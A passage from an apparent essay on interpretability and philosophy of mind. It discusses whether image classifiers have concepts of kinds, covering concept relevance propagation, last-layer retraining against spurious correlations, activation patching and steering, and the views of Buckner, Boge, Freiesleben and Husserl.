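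TCAV relates a class to a concept but does not show where in a picture the concept appears. Some of the researchers who ran the horse study later developed concept relevance propagation to show both. Like ordinary relevance propagation, it starts with the score for a label and works back to the pixels. At a chosen layer, however, it keeps only the relevance of one unit or group of units and sets the rest to zero before continuing. The resulting map shows where in the picture the contribution of that unit or group came from.

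Suppose a "dog" score of 6 consists of 4 from a fur unit and 2 from a collar unit. The ordinary map shows a total relevance of 6 spread over the animal. Concept relevance propagation splits it into two maps, one with 4 on the coat and the other with 2 around the neck. To find out what a unit stands for, the researcher looks at the pictures in which it was most relevant to the label. These can differ from the pictures that activate it most, because a unit may be very active without affecting that label.

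For the two cat classifiers, this could show the difference that the ordinary map doesn't, if separate units respond to fur and to the arrangement of parts. But people still have to name the units by looking at pictures, and Räz's objection that one region fits several descriptions applies here too. A unit that appears to detect fur may detect any fine, irregular texture.

The method could also help show whether a network labels varied dogs in the same way, which single maps leave open. If the relevance for a poodle on a sofa and a wolfhound in the rain passed through the same units, that would be some evidence of a shared internal state. Different units would mean that the network had arrived at the same label in different ways, which the two bright maps would not show.

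## Changing the representation to test whether the network uses it

Concept relevance propagation calculates what each unit contributed to a label without changing anything inside the network. Changing the activations tests more directly whether the network uses the information a probe can decode from them, and the results can differ from what the probe suggests.

### A network that labels the scenery

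Take an invented network that sorts pictures into cows and camels. Its unit $a_1$ is 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, and its unit $a_2$ is 1 for grass and 0 for sand. The cow score is

$$s = 0.2\,a_1 + 3\,a_2 - 1.6,$$

and the network answers "cow" if the score is positive and "camel" if it is negative.

| Picture | Score | Label | Score with $a_1$ fixed at 0.5 | Score with $a_2$ fixed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
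| Cow on grass | 1.6 | cow | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Camel on sand | −1.6 | camel | −1.5 | −0.1 |
| Cow on sand | −1.4 | camel (wrong) | −1.5 | 0.1 |
| Camel on grass | 1.4 | cow (wrong) | 1.5 | −0.1 |

A probe can identify the animal from $a_1$ without error, even in the swapped scenes. But fixing $a_1$ at 0.5, which removes all information about the animal, changes none of the four labels, because the network classifies the images by their scenery.

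The network still uses $a_1$ a little, though. Fixing $a_2$ at 0.5 makes the scenery neutral, and the small weight on the animal is then enough to make all four labels correct. Swapping the weights 0.2 and 3 would also make all four labels correct, without changing the units themselves.

### Retraining only the classification head

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found much the same situation in real networks. They used Waterbirds, a collection of pictures of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and 95% of the training pictures show the bird in its usual surroundings. The researchers took ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on several versions of Waterbirds. The table gives each network's accuracy on the group of test pictures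 where it did worst, such as waterbirds on land.

| Training pictures | Worst group, land and water backgrounds | Worst group, plain grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird half the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Plain grey background | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained only on matching backgrounds recognised the birds well when the background was removed. It used its original head, so that head must have given the bird some weight, as in the invented network. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a picture's class scores were close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

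They then froze the encoder, discarded the head and trained a new one on a small set with equal numbers of pictures from each combination of bird and background. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task was to recognise blond hair, and only 1% of the pictures showed blond men. A new head raised the worst group's accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%. Group DRO, which trains the whole network with extra weight on the groups it does badly on, reached 91.4% on the birds and 88.9% on CelebA. Retraining the head lowered average accuracy by about four points on both collections, because the average mostly reflects the common combinations, for which the shortcut works.

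A new head is effectively a linear probe whose output replaces the network's own. If it succeeds where the old head made errors, then the encoder held the information and the original classifier underused it.

The ResNet-50s may have learned about birds from ImageNet, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch. Each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a harder image in its bottom half, and the bottom half determined the correct label. When the two halves agreed in every training picture, the networks classified by the top digit and got 0% right in the worst group. A probe trained on balanced pictures could still decode the bottom half well when that half showed clothes or another digit, but much less well when it showed cars and trucks. When the halves agreed in only 99% of the training pictures, even cars and trucks were almost as easy to decode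 as from a network trained on the bottom halves alone. Hermann and Lampinen had found that a shortcut can suppress other features, but here a few exceptions in the training set largely prevented that.

Some biases come from layers before the head. Training a new head on repainted pictures raised a ResNet-50's share of shape answers from 21.4% to 34.0% on images with conflicting shape and texture. This was still far below the 81% for Geirhos and colleagues' network, which had trained entirely on such pictures. The new head also lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.0% to 65.1%.

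Later work clarified why the method helps. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* reports large gains even when the new head's training set contained few pictures from the worst group. This is puzzling if the old head failed because it learned from an unbalanced set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first suspected neural collapse. If each class's training vectors had collapsed to a mean dominated by the common background, a new head could learn the differences better from fresh pictures. But they found no sign of collapse within the usual length of training on four datasets.

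The improvement came from balancing the groups, since a new head brought none when its training set had the same mix of groups as the original one. Some methods improve the balance indirectly. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023), for example, gives more weight to pictures on which the original classifier does badly, which tend to be those with the unusual background. Hill and colleagues' result fits the simplest explanation, that a head relies on whatever predicts the label in its training pictures. The encoder seems to need less correction. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* found that ordinary training produces features about as good as those from methods designed to resist shortcuts.

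### Patching, erasure and steering

Retraining the head changes the classifier, so it can't show what the original classifier used. To test that, researchers keep the weights fixed and change the activations. The simplest way is to set single units to zero, as in the ablation studies. The methods below can also change whole vectors or single directions.

Activation patching uses two pictures, a source and a target. The researcher runs both through the network, replaces part of the target's activations with the corresponding part of the source's, and lets the network continue:

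$$h^{\,l}_{\text{target},\,i} \leftarrow h^{\,l}_{\text{source},\,i},$$

where $l$ is the layer and $i$ is the part being replaced, such as the vector for one image patch. If the output moves towards the source's output, the replaced part influences the answer. In the invented network, let the target be the camel on sand and the source the cow on grass. Patching $a_1$ raises the score only from −1.6 to −1.4, and the label is still "camel". Patching $a_2$ raises it to 1.4, and the label becomes "cow". A related method is causal tracing, which, as *Inference Dynamics* (2026) explains, restores selected activations to a run on a corrupted input and measures how much of the original behaviour returns.

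Erasure removes one direction from the activation vector. If $\hat w$ is a direction of length 1, for instance the one a probe uses, then

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w .$$

After erasure, every picture has the value zero along the erased direction. Removing any direction may do some harm, so *From Edges to Depth* erases a probe's direction for distance and then repeats the test with ten random directions. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) uses a partial form of erasure on vision transformers misled by words placed over a picture. It subtracts the unwanted direction only where a vector points along it, and tracks accuracy on clean pictures as it varies the strength of the subtraction. As a control, it makes the same change at an equal number of connections outside the group thought to be responsible.

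The result of erasing a value also depends on what replaces it. In the invented network, $a_2 = 0$ means sand, so replacing $a_2$ with zero makes the network label every picture "camel". Replacing it with its average of 0.5 instead makes every label correct.

Steering adds a direction instead of removing one. A common choice is the difference between the average activation vectors of two classes:

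$$v = \bar h_A - \bar h_B, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Unlike TCAV, steering takes a large step along the direction and records what the network does. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026), the size of the step depends on the picture. The method measures how far its vector extends along the direction for object A and replaces that amount with the same amount of object B's direction.

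A difference of averages contains everything that distinguishes the two sets of pictures. Suppose 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. The average vectors are (1, 0.95) for cows and (0, 0.05) for camels, so $v$ is (1, 0.9). Adding $v$ to the camel on sand raises the score by 2.9, to 1.3, and the label becomes "cow". Grass accounts for 2.7 of those 2.9 points. A probe that separates the animals without error must give $a_1$ more weight than $a_2$. One such probe has the direction (1, 0), and adding that direction instead of $v$ would leave the label at "camel".

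### Decodable and influential layers in a counting network

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* compares probing and patching in a single 12-layer vision transformer, which was trained first on ImageNet and then to count objects. The pictures contain one to ten black squares and rectangles, aligned with the patch grid so that each patch is either completely filled or empty. The network counted correctly in all the training and test pictures.

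In the main patching experiments, one picture contained objects A and B and the other only A, so the correct counts were 2 and 1. The researchers patched between the pictures in both directions, one layer at a time, exchanging the patches where B was present or missing, the patches showing A, or the CLS token. They also trained linear probes to read the count from the CLS token and from one randomly chosen object patch per picture.

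| Vectors | Layers where patching changed the count | How well probes read the count from such vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Object B, or the empty patches in its place | early | poorly in the early layers |
| Object A, present in both pictures | middle | weakly in the middle layers, above 90% in the final ones |
| CLS token | final | above 90% from the middle layers on |

In the early layers, patching in B added an object and patching in empty space removed one, as expected. More surprisingly, copying A's middle-layer vector from the two-object picture into the one-object picture made the network answer 2, even though A is the same object in the same place in both. Copying in the other direction changed the answer from 2 to 1. These vectors evidently carry information related to the total, although a probe could not read the total from them accurately.

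In the final layers, the mismatch was reversed. A probe could read the count from an object patch more than 90% of the time, but patching no longer affected the answer. A probe could also decode the count from the CLS token by the middle layers, long before patching that token had any effect.

The researchers repeated the patching on 20 pairs of pictures and found the same general pattern. When the pictures had more objects, patching the middle-layer vectors moved the answer towards the source's count without always reaching it. In one example, the source had four objects and the target had only one of them, a rectangle. Patching the rectangle's vector gave an answer of 2 at some layers. Adding one square's vector gave at most 3, and adding any two squares' vectors never gave 4.

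A possible explanation is that self-attention keeps copying information from the object patches into the CLS token in the middle layers, overwriting anything patched into the token too early. By the final layers, the object patches contain the count, but self-attention no longer copies it into the CLS token. The researchers call this explanation preliminary.

I think the finding of strong decodability without influence is the more secure of the two. The weak decoding in the middle layers may be due to overfitting. The probe was trained on 750 of the collection's 1,000 pictures, and each vector has 768 entries, so it could easily have overfitted. A larger training set or a nonlinear probe might have recovered more. Zhang and colleagues, who had probed multimodal systems for spatial information, report a related mismatch in Chameleon-7B, which handles text and images. A probe on its full activation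 vectors performed at ceiling in every layer, but interventions had their effect mainly around one early layer.

The transformer's results may not apply to object categories, because its task was counting. A count depends on the whole image, so a patch can hold it only after attention has brought in information from other patches. But a patch that shows a dog's muzzle contains evidence for "dog" from the start.

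### Reading class information with the network's own head

Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, studied categories in vision transformers trained to label pictures. They applied the classification head to the vector of every image patch at every layer, as Bersch and colleagues later did for the final layer. The head's weights for a class serve as a direction for that class, so no probe has to be trained. If $m$ of the $C$ classes score higher than the correct one, the patch's identifiability is

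$$r = 1 - \frac{m}{C}.$$

A patch scores 1 if the correct class ranks first, and 0.95 if 50 of the 1,000 classes rank above it.

In most of these networks, the head received only the final CLS token during training. Even so, in six transformers trained on ImageNet, the head ranked the correct class first for between 52% and 80% of the final patches. On average, this share rose from layer to layer. More pictures had at least one such patch than the network classified correctly, so some mislabelled pictures had them too.

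Vilas and colleagues then blocked attention in ViT-B/32, the smallest of these transformers. Without blocking, the correct class ranked first in 60.7% of final patches. Blocking attention between image patches reduced this to 0.12%, while blocking the patches' attention to the CLS token made no difference. A patch therefore has to combine information from other patches before the head can read a class from it, but it does not copy the class from the CLS token.

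Vilas and colleagues also removed parts of the picture. For patches showing the object, the correct class ranked first 71.9% of the time with the whole picture present and 44.7% with the surroundings removed. For patches showing the surroundings, it ranked first 56.2% of the time with the whole picture present and 38.7% with the object removed. They conclude that the head's class directions include typical context, which counts against treating these directions as category-level representations. However, the gap left by the missing patches may have revealed the object's outline, so 38.7% could overstate the effect of the surroundings.

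These experiments measured what information the head could extract from patches, but that information may not affect the network's label. To find out which patches affect the label, Vilas and colleagues calculated how the correct class's score at the CLS token would change if that token attended more to each patch. Accuracy stayed the same or improved when they removed up to 60% of the patches, starting with those ranked least important.

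For comparison, the researchers trained linear probes on ten pictures per class at every patch position and layer. In some inner layers the probes decoded the class more accurately than the head did, but how well a probe decoded the class from a patch did not significantly predict how much that patch affected the label. This is evidence that the network doesn't necessarily use the category information a probe can decode. The comparison isn't quite fair to the probes, though, because the researchers ranked patches by decoding success for the probes and by estimated influence for the other method.

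### Steering a description from one class to another

The most direct tests of class directions come from systems that describe images in words. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-NeXT, in which a CLIP encoder passes image vectors to a language model. They averaged the language model's activations over all image token positions and trained linear probes to predict the image's ImageNet class. Probes throughout the model did about as well as linear classifiers on self-supervised vision encoders.

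For steering, the researchers chose random pairs of classes, took the difference between their average vectors, and added it at every position in the picture. A second language model rated how far the answers had moved towards the target class and whether they were still coherent, and human raters largely agreed with its ratings. Steering changed the answers in predictable ways. When a photograph of a chicken was steered towards "pizza", the answer described a roast chicken at moderate strength and a pizza at full strength. Hay bales on a farm were described as a picnic, which kept the outdoor setting.

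Steering along a direction has an effect only if later layers respond to it, while a probe only needs the direction to separate the labels at one layer. In LLaVA-NeXT, probes kept working in the deeper layers, but steering of the same strength had less and less effect there. Setting all the picture positions to zero after layer 12 left the answers almost as coherent as before, which suggests that the language model had already moved the relevant information to the text positions. The fading effect of steering is better evidence, because a coherent answer can still name the wrong object. These results for object classes resemble the result for the final patches in the counting network.

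Successful steering also doesn't establish what the direction represents. When Rajaram and colleagues steered a picture of a pot towards "groom", the model generated a description of a man in a suit and tie at a podium, apparently about to give a speech. Formal clothes may have contributed more to that direction than marriage did. A sum of 20 sparse-autoencoder features steered about as well as the full vector, so a class direction that works can be a combination of separate features.

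A probe's direction can likewise mix features that a model uses with features it doesn't use. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, showed this in a language model that judged statements true or false. Only 12 of the 100 autoencoder features most aligned with a probe for truth were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing sets of features that ranked highly on both measures changed 13% to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

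Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested more systems and used better-matched pictures. They took pairs of pictures, many from image-editing collections, that differed in whether an object such as a cat or an apple was present. They then averaged the difference in a model's internal representations over 100 pairs to get a direction for that object. Because the rest of the scene stays largely the same within a pair, this direction should contain less information about the background than a difference between two ordinary classes. Adding it to the representations made six multimodal models mention the missing object 40% to 65% of the time at the best layer.

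Deng and colleagues also subtracted the direction while the object was in view. The models then mentioned the object much less often, especially when the direction was subtracted in deeper layers. This is evidence that the models normally depend on something along that direction. But the researchers' measure of internal support for the object's name also rose enormously. They suggest that later processing compensates for the missing object using information from the picture, but acknowledge that confirming this would take other methods.

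None of these experiments shows that varied members of a category share one state. A stricter test would identify a candidate "dog" component and patch its activation from a picture of a poodle into the network's processing of a picture of a cat. The network should then label the cat a dog. Swapping the same component's activations between pictures of a poodle and a wolfhound should leave both labelled as dogs. *Inference Dynamics* describes a general form of this approach, causal abstraction, which tests whether parts of a network respond to interventions as the variables in a simpler causal model would.

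### When an intervention misleads

Editing an activation vector may produce one that no picture would. Suppose a layer's units cannot go below zero, and a researcher erases the direction (0.8, 0.6) from the vector (3, 1). The result is (0.6, −0.8), which gives later layers a negative value they have never received from the second unit. If the label changes, the cause may be the unfamiliar values rather than the missing information. Deng and colleagues found that steering at five times the normal strength in the last layers made the models fail to name the target object, even though their output was closer to it in meaning. Testing random directions, changing the strength gradually and checking unrelated abilities help detect such damage. Patching has an advantage because each replaced part comes from a real picture, though the combination may still be unnatural.

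Blanking out part of a picture raises the same problem. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the digit in the top half of each image with black, they noted that the blank area might push the network toward predicting a 1, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0.

An unchanged label can mislead too, because a network may have another copy of the same information. Suppose two units, $a_1$ and $a_3$, both equal 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, and the score is $2\max(a_1, a_3) - 1$. A cow scores 1, and still scores 1 if either unit is set to zero, so testing the units one at a time would suggest that the network uses neither. Setting both to zero lowers the score to −1. *ICON decomposition* (2026) cites work in which erasing a decodable property often left a model's predictions unchanged, and takes this to confirm that decodable information can be irrelevant to behaviour. That inference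 requires the erasure to remove every usable copy of the property, including any that a linear probe can't find. The erasure must also leave other information intact, since damage elsewhere could change the predictions for unrelated reasons.

Even when changing a vector clearly changes the network's answer, the result may not show what the vector represents. In the counting network, patching the middle-layer vectors for object A changed the answer, but those vectors might encode a rough total, the presence of other objects, or some intermediate quantity with no everyday name. Patching alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it transfers everything in the vector at once. For a supposed "dog" vector, a researcher would have to vary fur, pose, background and species separately and see which ones change the effect.

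## Whether classifiers have concepts of kinds

Patching and erasure can show what an internal state does. Whether that state is a concept of dogs also depends on what counts as a concept, and philosophers who accept much the same experimental results disagree about that. Some think networks solve an old puzzle about how general ideas come from particular examples. Others think sorting things by similarity could never produce a concept, however well it works.

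### General ideas from particular examples

In 1690 John Locke wrote that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene, "but all and none of these at once". George Berkeley mocked this idea because nobody can picture such a triangle. He and David Hume proposed that people reason with particular triangles and let them stand for the rest. This requires the mind to pick suitable examples and ignore their irrelevant features, an ability Hume could only attribute to a "magical faculty in the soul".

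Buckner, in *Empiricism without Magic*, argues that deep convolutional networks show how general categories could be abstracted from particular examples, through a process he calls transformational abstraction. Layer by layer, the network turns pictures of a category's members into a format more tolerant of nuisance variation, meaning differences such as position, size and angle that don't affect what a thing is. The pixels of a chair seen from the front may resemble those of some other object more than those of the same chair seen from behind. Buckner borrows a comparison from neuroscience, in which the regions that different categories occupy in the space of possible images start out tangled, like sheets of paper crumpled into a ball. Each layer unfolds them a little, until a flat boundary can separate them.

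Convolutional classifiers recognise objects mainly through two operations, convolution and pooling. Convolution applies the same feature detector, such as one for vertical edges, at every position. Pooling then takes a group of neighbouring positions and passes on only the largest activation. Suppose an edge detector gives 0.1, 0.9, 0 and 0 at four neighbouring positions for one picture, and 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.9 for another in which the edge is further to the right. After pooling, both pictures have the value 0.9, so the next layer can combine edges into corners without a separate detector for every exact position. Repeating these operations over many layers allows the network to detect shapes, and then objects such as chairs.

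On this account, the general idea of a triangle is a region of activation space rather than a mental picture, so it doesn't need contradictory features. Running the transformations backwards would produce the particular examples that Hume's account requires. Networks can generate images of chairs from new angles and of chairs that lie between two existing designs. The reversal is imperfect because pooling discards exact positions. Researchers have to add assumptions or train extra layers to fill them in.

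Buckner doesn't claim that convolutional networks are a route to general intelligence, or that they have concepts in Frege's sense, which are shared among people and subject to objective standards. He also doesn't claim that only deep networks could sort pictures this way. A network with three layers and unlimited units could in principle approximate any continuous function, but nobody could train it to do the same job in practice. He thinks the networks share the brain's general method of alternating linear and nonlinear steps, but not its wiring. He grants that adversarial examples reveal a real difference between networks and people, but considers it unimportant for explaining how mammals sort natural scenes.

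Vision transformers are a problem for the part of the argument that credits convolution and pooling. They have no pooling between layers and apply no small sliding filters after cutting the picture into patches, yet they classify photographs at least as well as convolutional networks. Buckner leaves some room for this, since he mentions a dispute over whether this particular kind of pooling is needed and says only that something must combine the evidence from different positions. Self-attention might do that. But then the explanation is just that many layers of linear and nonlinear steps build up tolerance, which is plausible but no longer explains why one design succeeds where others fail.

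A more serious difficulty is that a network can tolerate variation without getting the category right. Pooling discards positions whether or not they matter. BagNets, which ignore how parts are arranged, are very tolerant, and so were the networks that accepted animals with one half flipped. Buckner calls one format more abstract than another, relative to a range of tasks, if it better tolerates the variation that those tasks involve. A detector that finds snow in any light and from any angle is abstract in this sense, and it helps to label huskies if all the huskies in a collection stand on snow. Transformational abstraction explains how a network can group very different pictures together, but it doesn't show that the groups are kinds.

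### Categories that nobody labelled

The snow detector raises the question of where a network's groupings come from. López-Rubio, in *Throwing light on black boxes*, adopts the same modest notion of a concept and argues that many visual categories are already present in the pictures. His main evidence is the object detectors that appear in networks trained only to name scenes. Networks with the same design and training procedure learn to detect tables from pictures of kitchens, beds from pictures of bedrooms and trees from pictures of parks. He concludes that these categories can't have been built into the design.

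López-Rubio accepts that the network starts with a built-in assumption. Because it uses convolution, it treats the same thing as able to appear anywhere in a picture, which he describes as a general notion of an object. He also argues that visual categories don't depend on grammar, because these networks process no sentences. His argument is convincing for sorting, but it doesn't count against Brandom or Sellars, who never denied that something without language could sort things reliably.

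People chose the scene labels, which weakens the claim that nobody supplied the categories. A bedroom is by definition a room for sleeping in, so the label "bedroom" carries a good deal of information about beds. López-Rubio can correctly answer that the label doesn't indicate which part of the picture is the bed, or that there is such a thing to find, so the network did have to find it. An encoder trained without labels, such as DINO, is a better test, although people still choose its training pictures.

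Another problem is that López-Rubio's definition of a unit's category rules out error, which recognising a member of a kind has to allow for. He defines the category as the set of all visual stimuli that push the unit's activation above a threshold. If the unit that people call an airplane detector also responds to a white ellipsoid, then the ellipsoid belongs to the unit's category and the unit hasn't made a mistake. López-Rubio leaves it to people to decide which concept a category goes with, so any standard of correctness comes from them rather than from the network.

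His most distinctive claim is that some categories include their typical surroundings. The evidence comes from generative adversarial networks, which make pictures instead of labelling them. One part produces images while another tries to tell them from real photographs, and each improves by competing with the other. In a network that generated conference rooms, about 20 of the 512 units in one layer produced the curtains. Switching these units off one at a time removed more and more curtains without affecting the other objects. When researchers switched on the units for windows, a window appeared and the wall and furniture changed to fit it, sometimes with reflections. Trying to put a door in the sky usually had no effect.

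López-Rubio takes this to mean that the category "door" includes where doors are found. But the units for doors may have worked as usual in the sky, with later layers suppressing the result because it didn't fit the scene. In that case, information about surroundings would be stored elsewhere in the network. The evidence for classifiers is more direct. Vilas and colleagues found that patches showing only the surroundings often encoded the object's class. If López-Rubio is right about classifiers too, that counts against their having concepts of kinds, because a category of cow that partly consists of pasture would exclude a cow on a beach, which is still a cow.

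### Stand-ins for concepts

Boge takes a middle position. He thinks that networks develop only functional concept proxies, which are internal states that act as concepts in some tasks but not in all. More precisely, a part of a network is a functional concept proxy, relative to a set of tasks $T$, if it plays the same causal roles as a concept in every task in $T$ but fails to do so in at least one task outside $T$. A concept's causal roles are its contributions to a creature's conclusions and behaviour.

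The first half of this definition is easy to meet. Boge accepts that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for "person", though only because its designers built one in. He finds deep networks special because they develop proxies themselves. He cites an experiment in which switching off an image generator's tree units removed trees from its pictures, and compares the result to what happens in Alzheimer's disease. Patients who fail to name a particular item in a picture tend to fail with the same item when sorting or defining, as if they had lost the concept itself.

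To show that something is only a proxy for a concept, one has to find tasks in which it stops working like the concept. Boge looks for two signs, missing links to other concepts and meaningless links. He expects missing links because people can keep connecting a concept to new ones, whereas an ordinary network learns to reduce one fixed measure of error. A student who at first knows only that epigenetics sounds like genetics can later connect it to diabetes, antibiotics and much else. His example of a meaningless link comes from an image generator that put greyish-violet smudges in its bedrooms. Researchers removed the smudges by switching off the units that caused them, not by teaching the network anything. No person would learn that smudges go with beds, so Boge thinks that correlations between patterns of pixels explain the generator at least as well as a concept of beds would.

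Boge's evidence about classifiers comes from adversarial examples. A network trained to withstand one kind of adversarial change still fails on others, such as simulated snow or fog, and heavier snow doesn't reliably cause more errors than light snow. Altering a few pixels can be enough to change the label. Networks correctly label some pictures that are far from anything in the training set, but mislabel them once their pixel values are slightly shifted and rescaled, although people still see the same object. Boge suggests that training links the network's units to certain pixel patterns, so a change that breaks the link changes the label even if a person would notice no difference.

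One could reply that the network has concepts, but unfamiliar ones, since the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied help label ordinary photographs. Boge thinks this stretches the word "concept" too far. If a police officer failed to recognise a wanted man because the man had put on a little make-up, nobody would explain the mistake by saying the officer had an alien concept of him. Another reply is that the tests are unfair, because a classifier has to pick a label from a fixed list, and people can sometimes guess which wrong label it will pick. Boge answers that the studies of people's guesses covered only adversarial examples that happen to make some sense to people.

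These answers are reasonable, but the argument from meaningless links is less secure. The smudges came from a generator, and a classifier's errors may have other causes. People also make false connections without losing the concepts, like the undergraduates who thought that spiders were insects. Boge could reply that "spider" and "insect" both mean something, while a smudge doesn't. That is clear for people, but the argument can't assume it for the network, because whether anything has meaning for the network is what's in dispute.

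The argument from missing links is stronger for a pure classifier, because its task never requires it to use the fact that dogs are animals. Boge expected that systems with several kinds of input might one day make it easier to defend the claim that such systems have real concepts. Researchers can at least test for these links in systems that take a picture as input and answer questions about it.

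### Success that nobody can explain

Researchers name networks that rely on shortcuts after the horse Clever Hans. Boge describes the opposite case, which he calls the Actually Smart Hans Problem. A network might make correct predictions that nobody understands, because it has developed a proxy for a feature that is real and holds generally but that no person has a concept of.

His examples come from physics. In one experiment, a network learned to detect a hypothetical particle in simulated collisions, using only basic measurements. The researchers then reweighted the data so that the particle's mass, which physicists calculate from those measurements, no longer distinguished collisions with the particle from those without it. In the simpler of two simulations, the network's performance fell to chance. In the other, it did so only after they also removed the information in a quantity related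 to the angles at which particles flew off. The network had evidently been using the information in both quantities, although neither was among its inputs.

Another network, SciNet, learned to predict the motion of a pendulum by compressing its input into three units. One unit tracked the stiffness of the spring in the equation, another tracked the damping, and the third stayed almost inactive. The researchers could see this only because they already knew which two constants to plot the activations against. Network dissection has the same limitation with image classifiers because it relies on a list of labelled concepts.

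Boge thinks the problem is worse with proxies than it would be with concepts. A system with real concepts could presumably explain what it had found, while one with proxies might mix the discovery with nonsense. He says this could easily happen, not that it must. The argument still works if he is wrong about proxies, because scientists could also fail to understand a network whose concepts were genuine but unfamiliar.

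### Learned, but not stored in one place

Freiesleben requires less than Boge does to say that a network has learned a concept. He counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. Learning it means being fairly good at deciding what it applies to and being able to do the tasks that depend on it. By this standard, he thinks networks probably learn some human concepts and some that people don't have. Networks trained on one task often do well on another after a little further training, which supports the claim that they learn human concepts, and adversarial examples suggest that they learn others too. He denies that single units hold these concepts, since the units that supposedly do so match them poorly and don't share their functional role.

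Freiesleben begins from the training goal of choosing the most probable label given the pixels. If every wrong label counts as equally bad, training penalizes calling a leopard a cheetah as much as calling it an elephant. The goal doesn't refer to kinds or to what their members have in common. In earlier work, Freiesleben and colleagues had argued that networks represent only conditional probabilities, meaning how probable each label is given the pixels. He later allowed that a network may have to learn concepts to estimate these probabilities well.

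His conclusion is easier to accept than it may seem, because "human concept" is a broad term. Snow is a human concept, so a network that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the image has learned a human concept, though not the one its label names. A network can therefore learn some human concepts without having a concept of any of the kinds on its list of labels.

Similarly, the claim that a network stores the concept of a dog across many units is informative only if it identifies a part of the network that is specific to dogs, such as a direction or a small set of directions. The network as a whole meets Freiesleben's two conditions for representing dogs, taken literally, but it meets them just as well for buses. His definition allows for more specific parts, and the ablations of groups of units are a better guide to them than the search for a single dog unit.

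Some of the dispute comes from the word "representation". According to Freiesleben, the philosopher Eamon Duede blames much of the confusion on mixing a functional sense of the word with a relational one. Roughly, a state is a representation in the functional sense because of what it does inside a system, and in the relational sense because it stands for something outside. If ablating a direction makes the "dog" label disappear, that is evidence about the direction's function. But the ablation would give the same result whether the direction stands for dogs or for a texture that dogs usually have, so it can't show which of the two the direction represents in the relational sense.

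Freiesleben and Boge disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they mean different things by representation. Freiesleben uses "represent" as scientists do when they say that $m$ represents mass in Newton's law of gravity, even though the equation has no concept of mass. Boge wants to know whether a network has representations of its own, as people and animals do. A direction could represent dogs in the first sense even if the network had only a proxy for them in the second.

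### Why likeness might not be enough

Edmund Husserl objected to the empiricist theory that people form general ideas by noticing similarities and leaving out differences. His objection would defeat any attempt to derive concepts from similarity alone. If Buckner is right that convolutional networks implement this theory, the objection applies to them too.

Take a red triangle, a red square and a green triangle. The red triangle resembles the square in one way and the green triangle in another. To form the idea of red, a learner has to group the first two by the right resemblance, so something must make it the right one. There seem to be two possible answers:

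1. The two things are alike in colour. This already uses the idea of one and the same respect, colour, in which they are alike, so the explanation is circular.
2. Their resemblance is like other resemblances that the learner has met before. But those resemble one another in various ways too, so the same question comes up again, and again after every further answer.

Husserl concluded that likeness presupposes identity and so can't explain it. Jerry Fodor later argued similarly that we can't say what makes two ideas similar in content without first knowing what makes them the same in content.

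Identity matters because reasoning depends on it. "All dogs are mammals" and "Rex is a dog" imply that Rex is a mammal only if "dog" means the same thing both times. Identity is transitive, so if $a = b$ and $b = c$, then $a = c$, but likeness need not be. Suppose three activation vectors of equal length lie in a plane at 0°, 40° and 80°, and two vectors count as alike if their cosine is above 0.7. The first is like the second and the second is like the third (both cosines are 0.77), but the first is not like the third (0.17).

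W. V. Quine argued that a child can learn to say "water" whenever water is present, without any idea of one water as opposed to another. To use "dog" properly, however, the child has to know what counts as the same dog again, and when there are two dogs rather than one. Quine thought that children learn this from the parts of language that deal with identity and number, such as plurals and pronouns, though later research suggests that they can do it before they have mastered a language. A classifier that gives the label "dog" both to one dog and to a pack has learned something closer to "water", since it registers the presence of dog without distinguishing one dog from several.

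The regress has a fairly good answer if the question is only how a network sorts things. If the red triangle has the vector (1, 1), the red square (1, 0) and the green triangle (0, 1), then the red triangle is equally far from the other two, and distance alone can't determine which one it belongs with. But a classification head with the weights (1, 0) gives the two red things a score of 1 and the green one a score of 0, while the weights (0, 1) pick out the triangles. Training determines the weights, and the network then applies the same ones to every picture. It doesn't have to identify the respect in which the pictures are alike, and no further resemblance is involved.

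It is harder to determine what a classifier's representation is about. The weights (1, 0) aren't enough to determine whether the network has picked out red things or things with some property that went with red during training. Two networks will also draw slightly different boundaries, and a defender of Husserl would ask in what sense they could then share a concept. One possible answer is that concepts depend on two systems. A statistical system learns what typical dogs look like, and once it comes close enough, it activates a symbol in a separate system that handles identity, number and logic. This is consistent with Fodor's idea that experience with typical examples can lead a mind to "lock" on to a property. An image classifier would then be part of the explanation of concepts, but would not have concepts itself.

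One could also reject the demand for exactly the same meaning, since people reason with everyday categories even though the boundaries are vague and people disagree about borderline cases. This is a fair point about words like "chair", but it doesn't explain how reasoning works with meanings that are only similar. The accuracy of classifiers doesn't help explain this, because labelling a photograph doesn't require such reasoning.

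### Testing for parts and for objects

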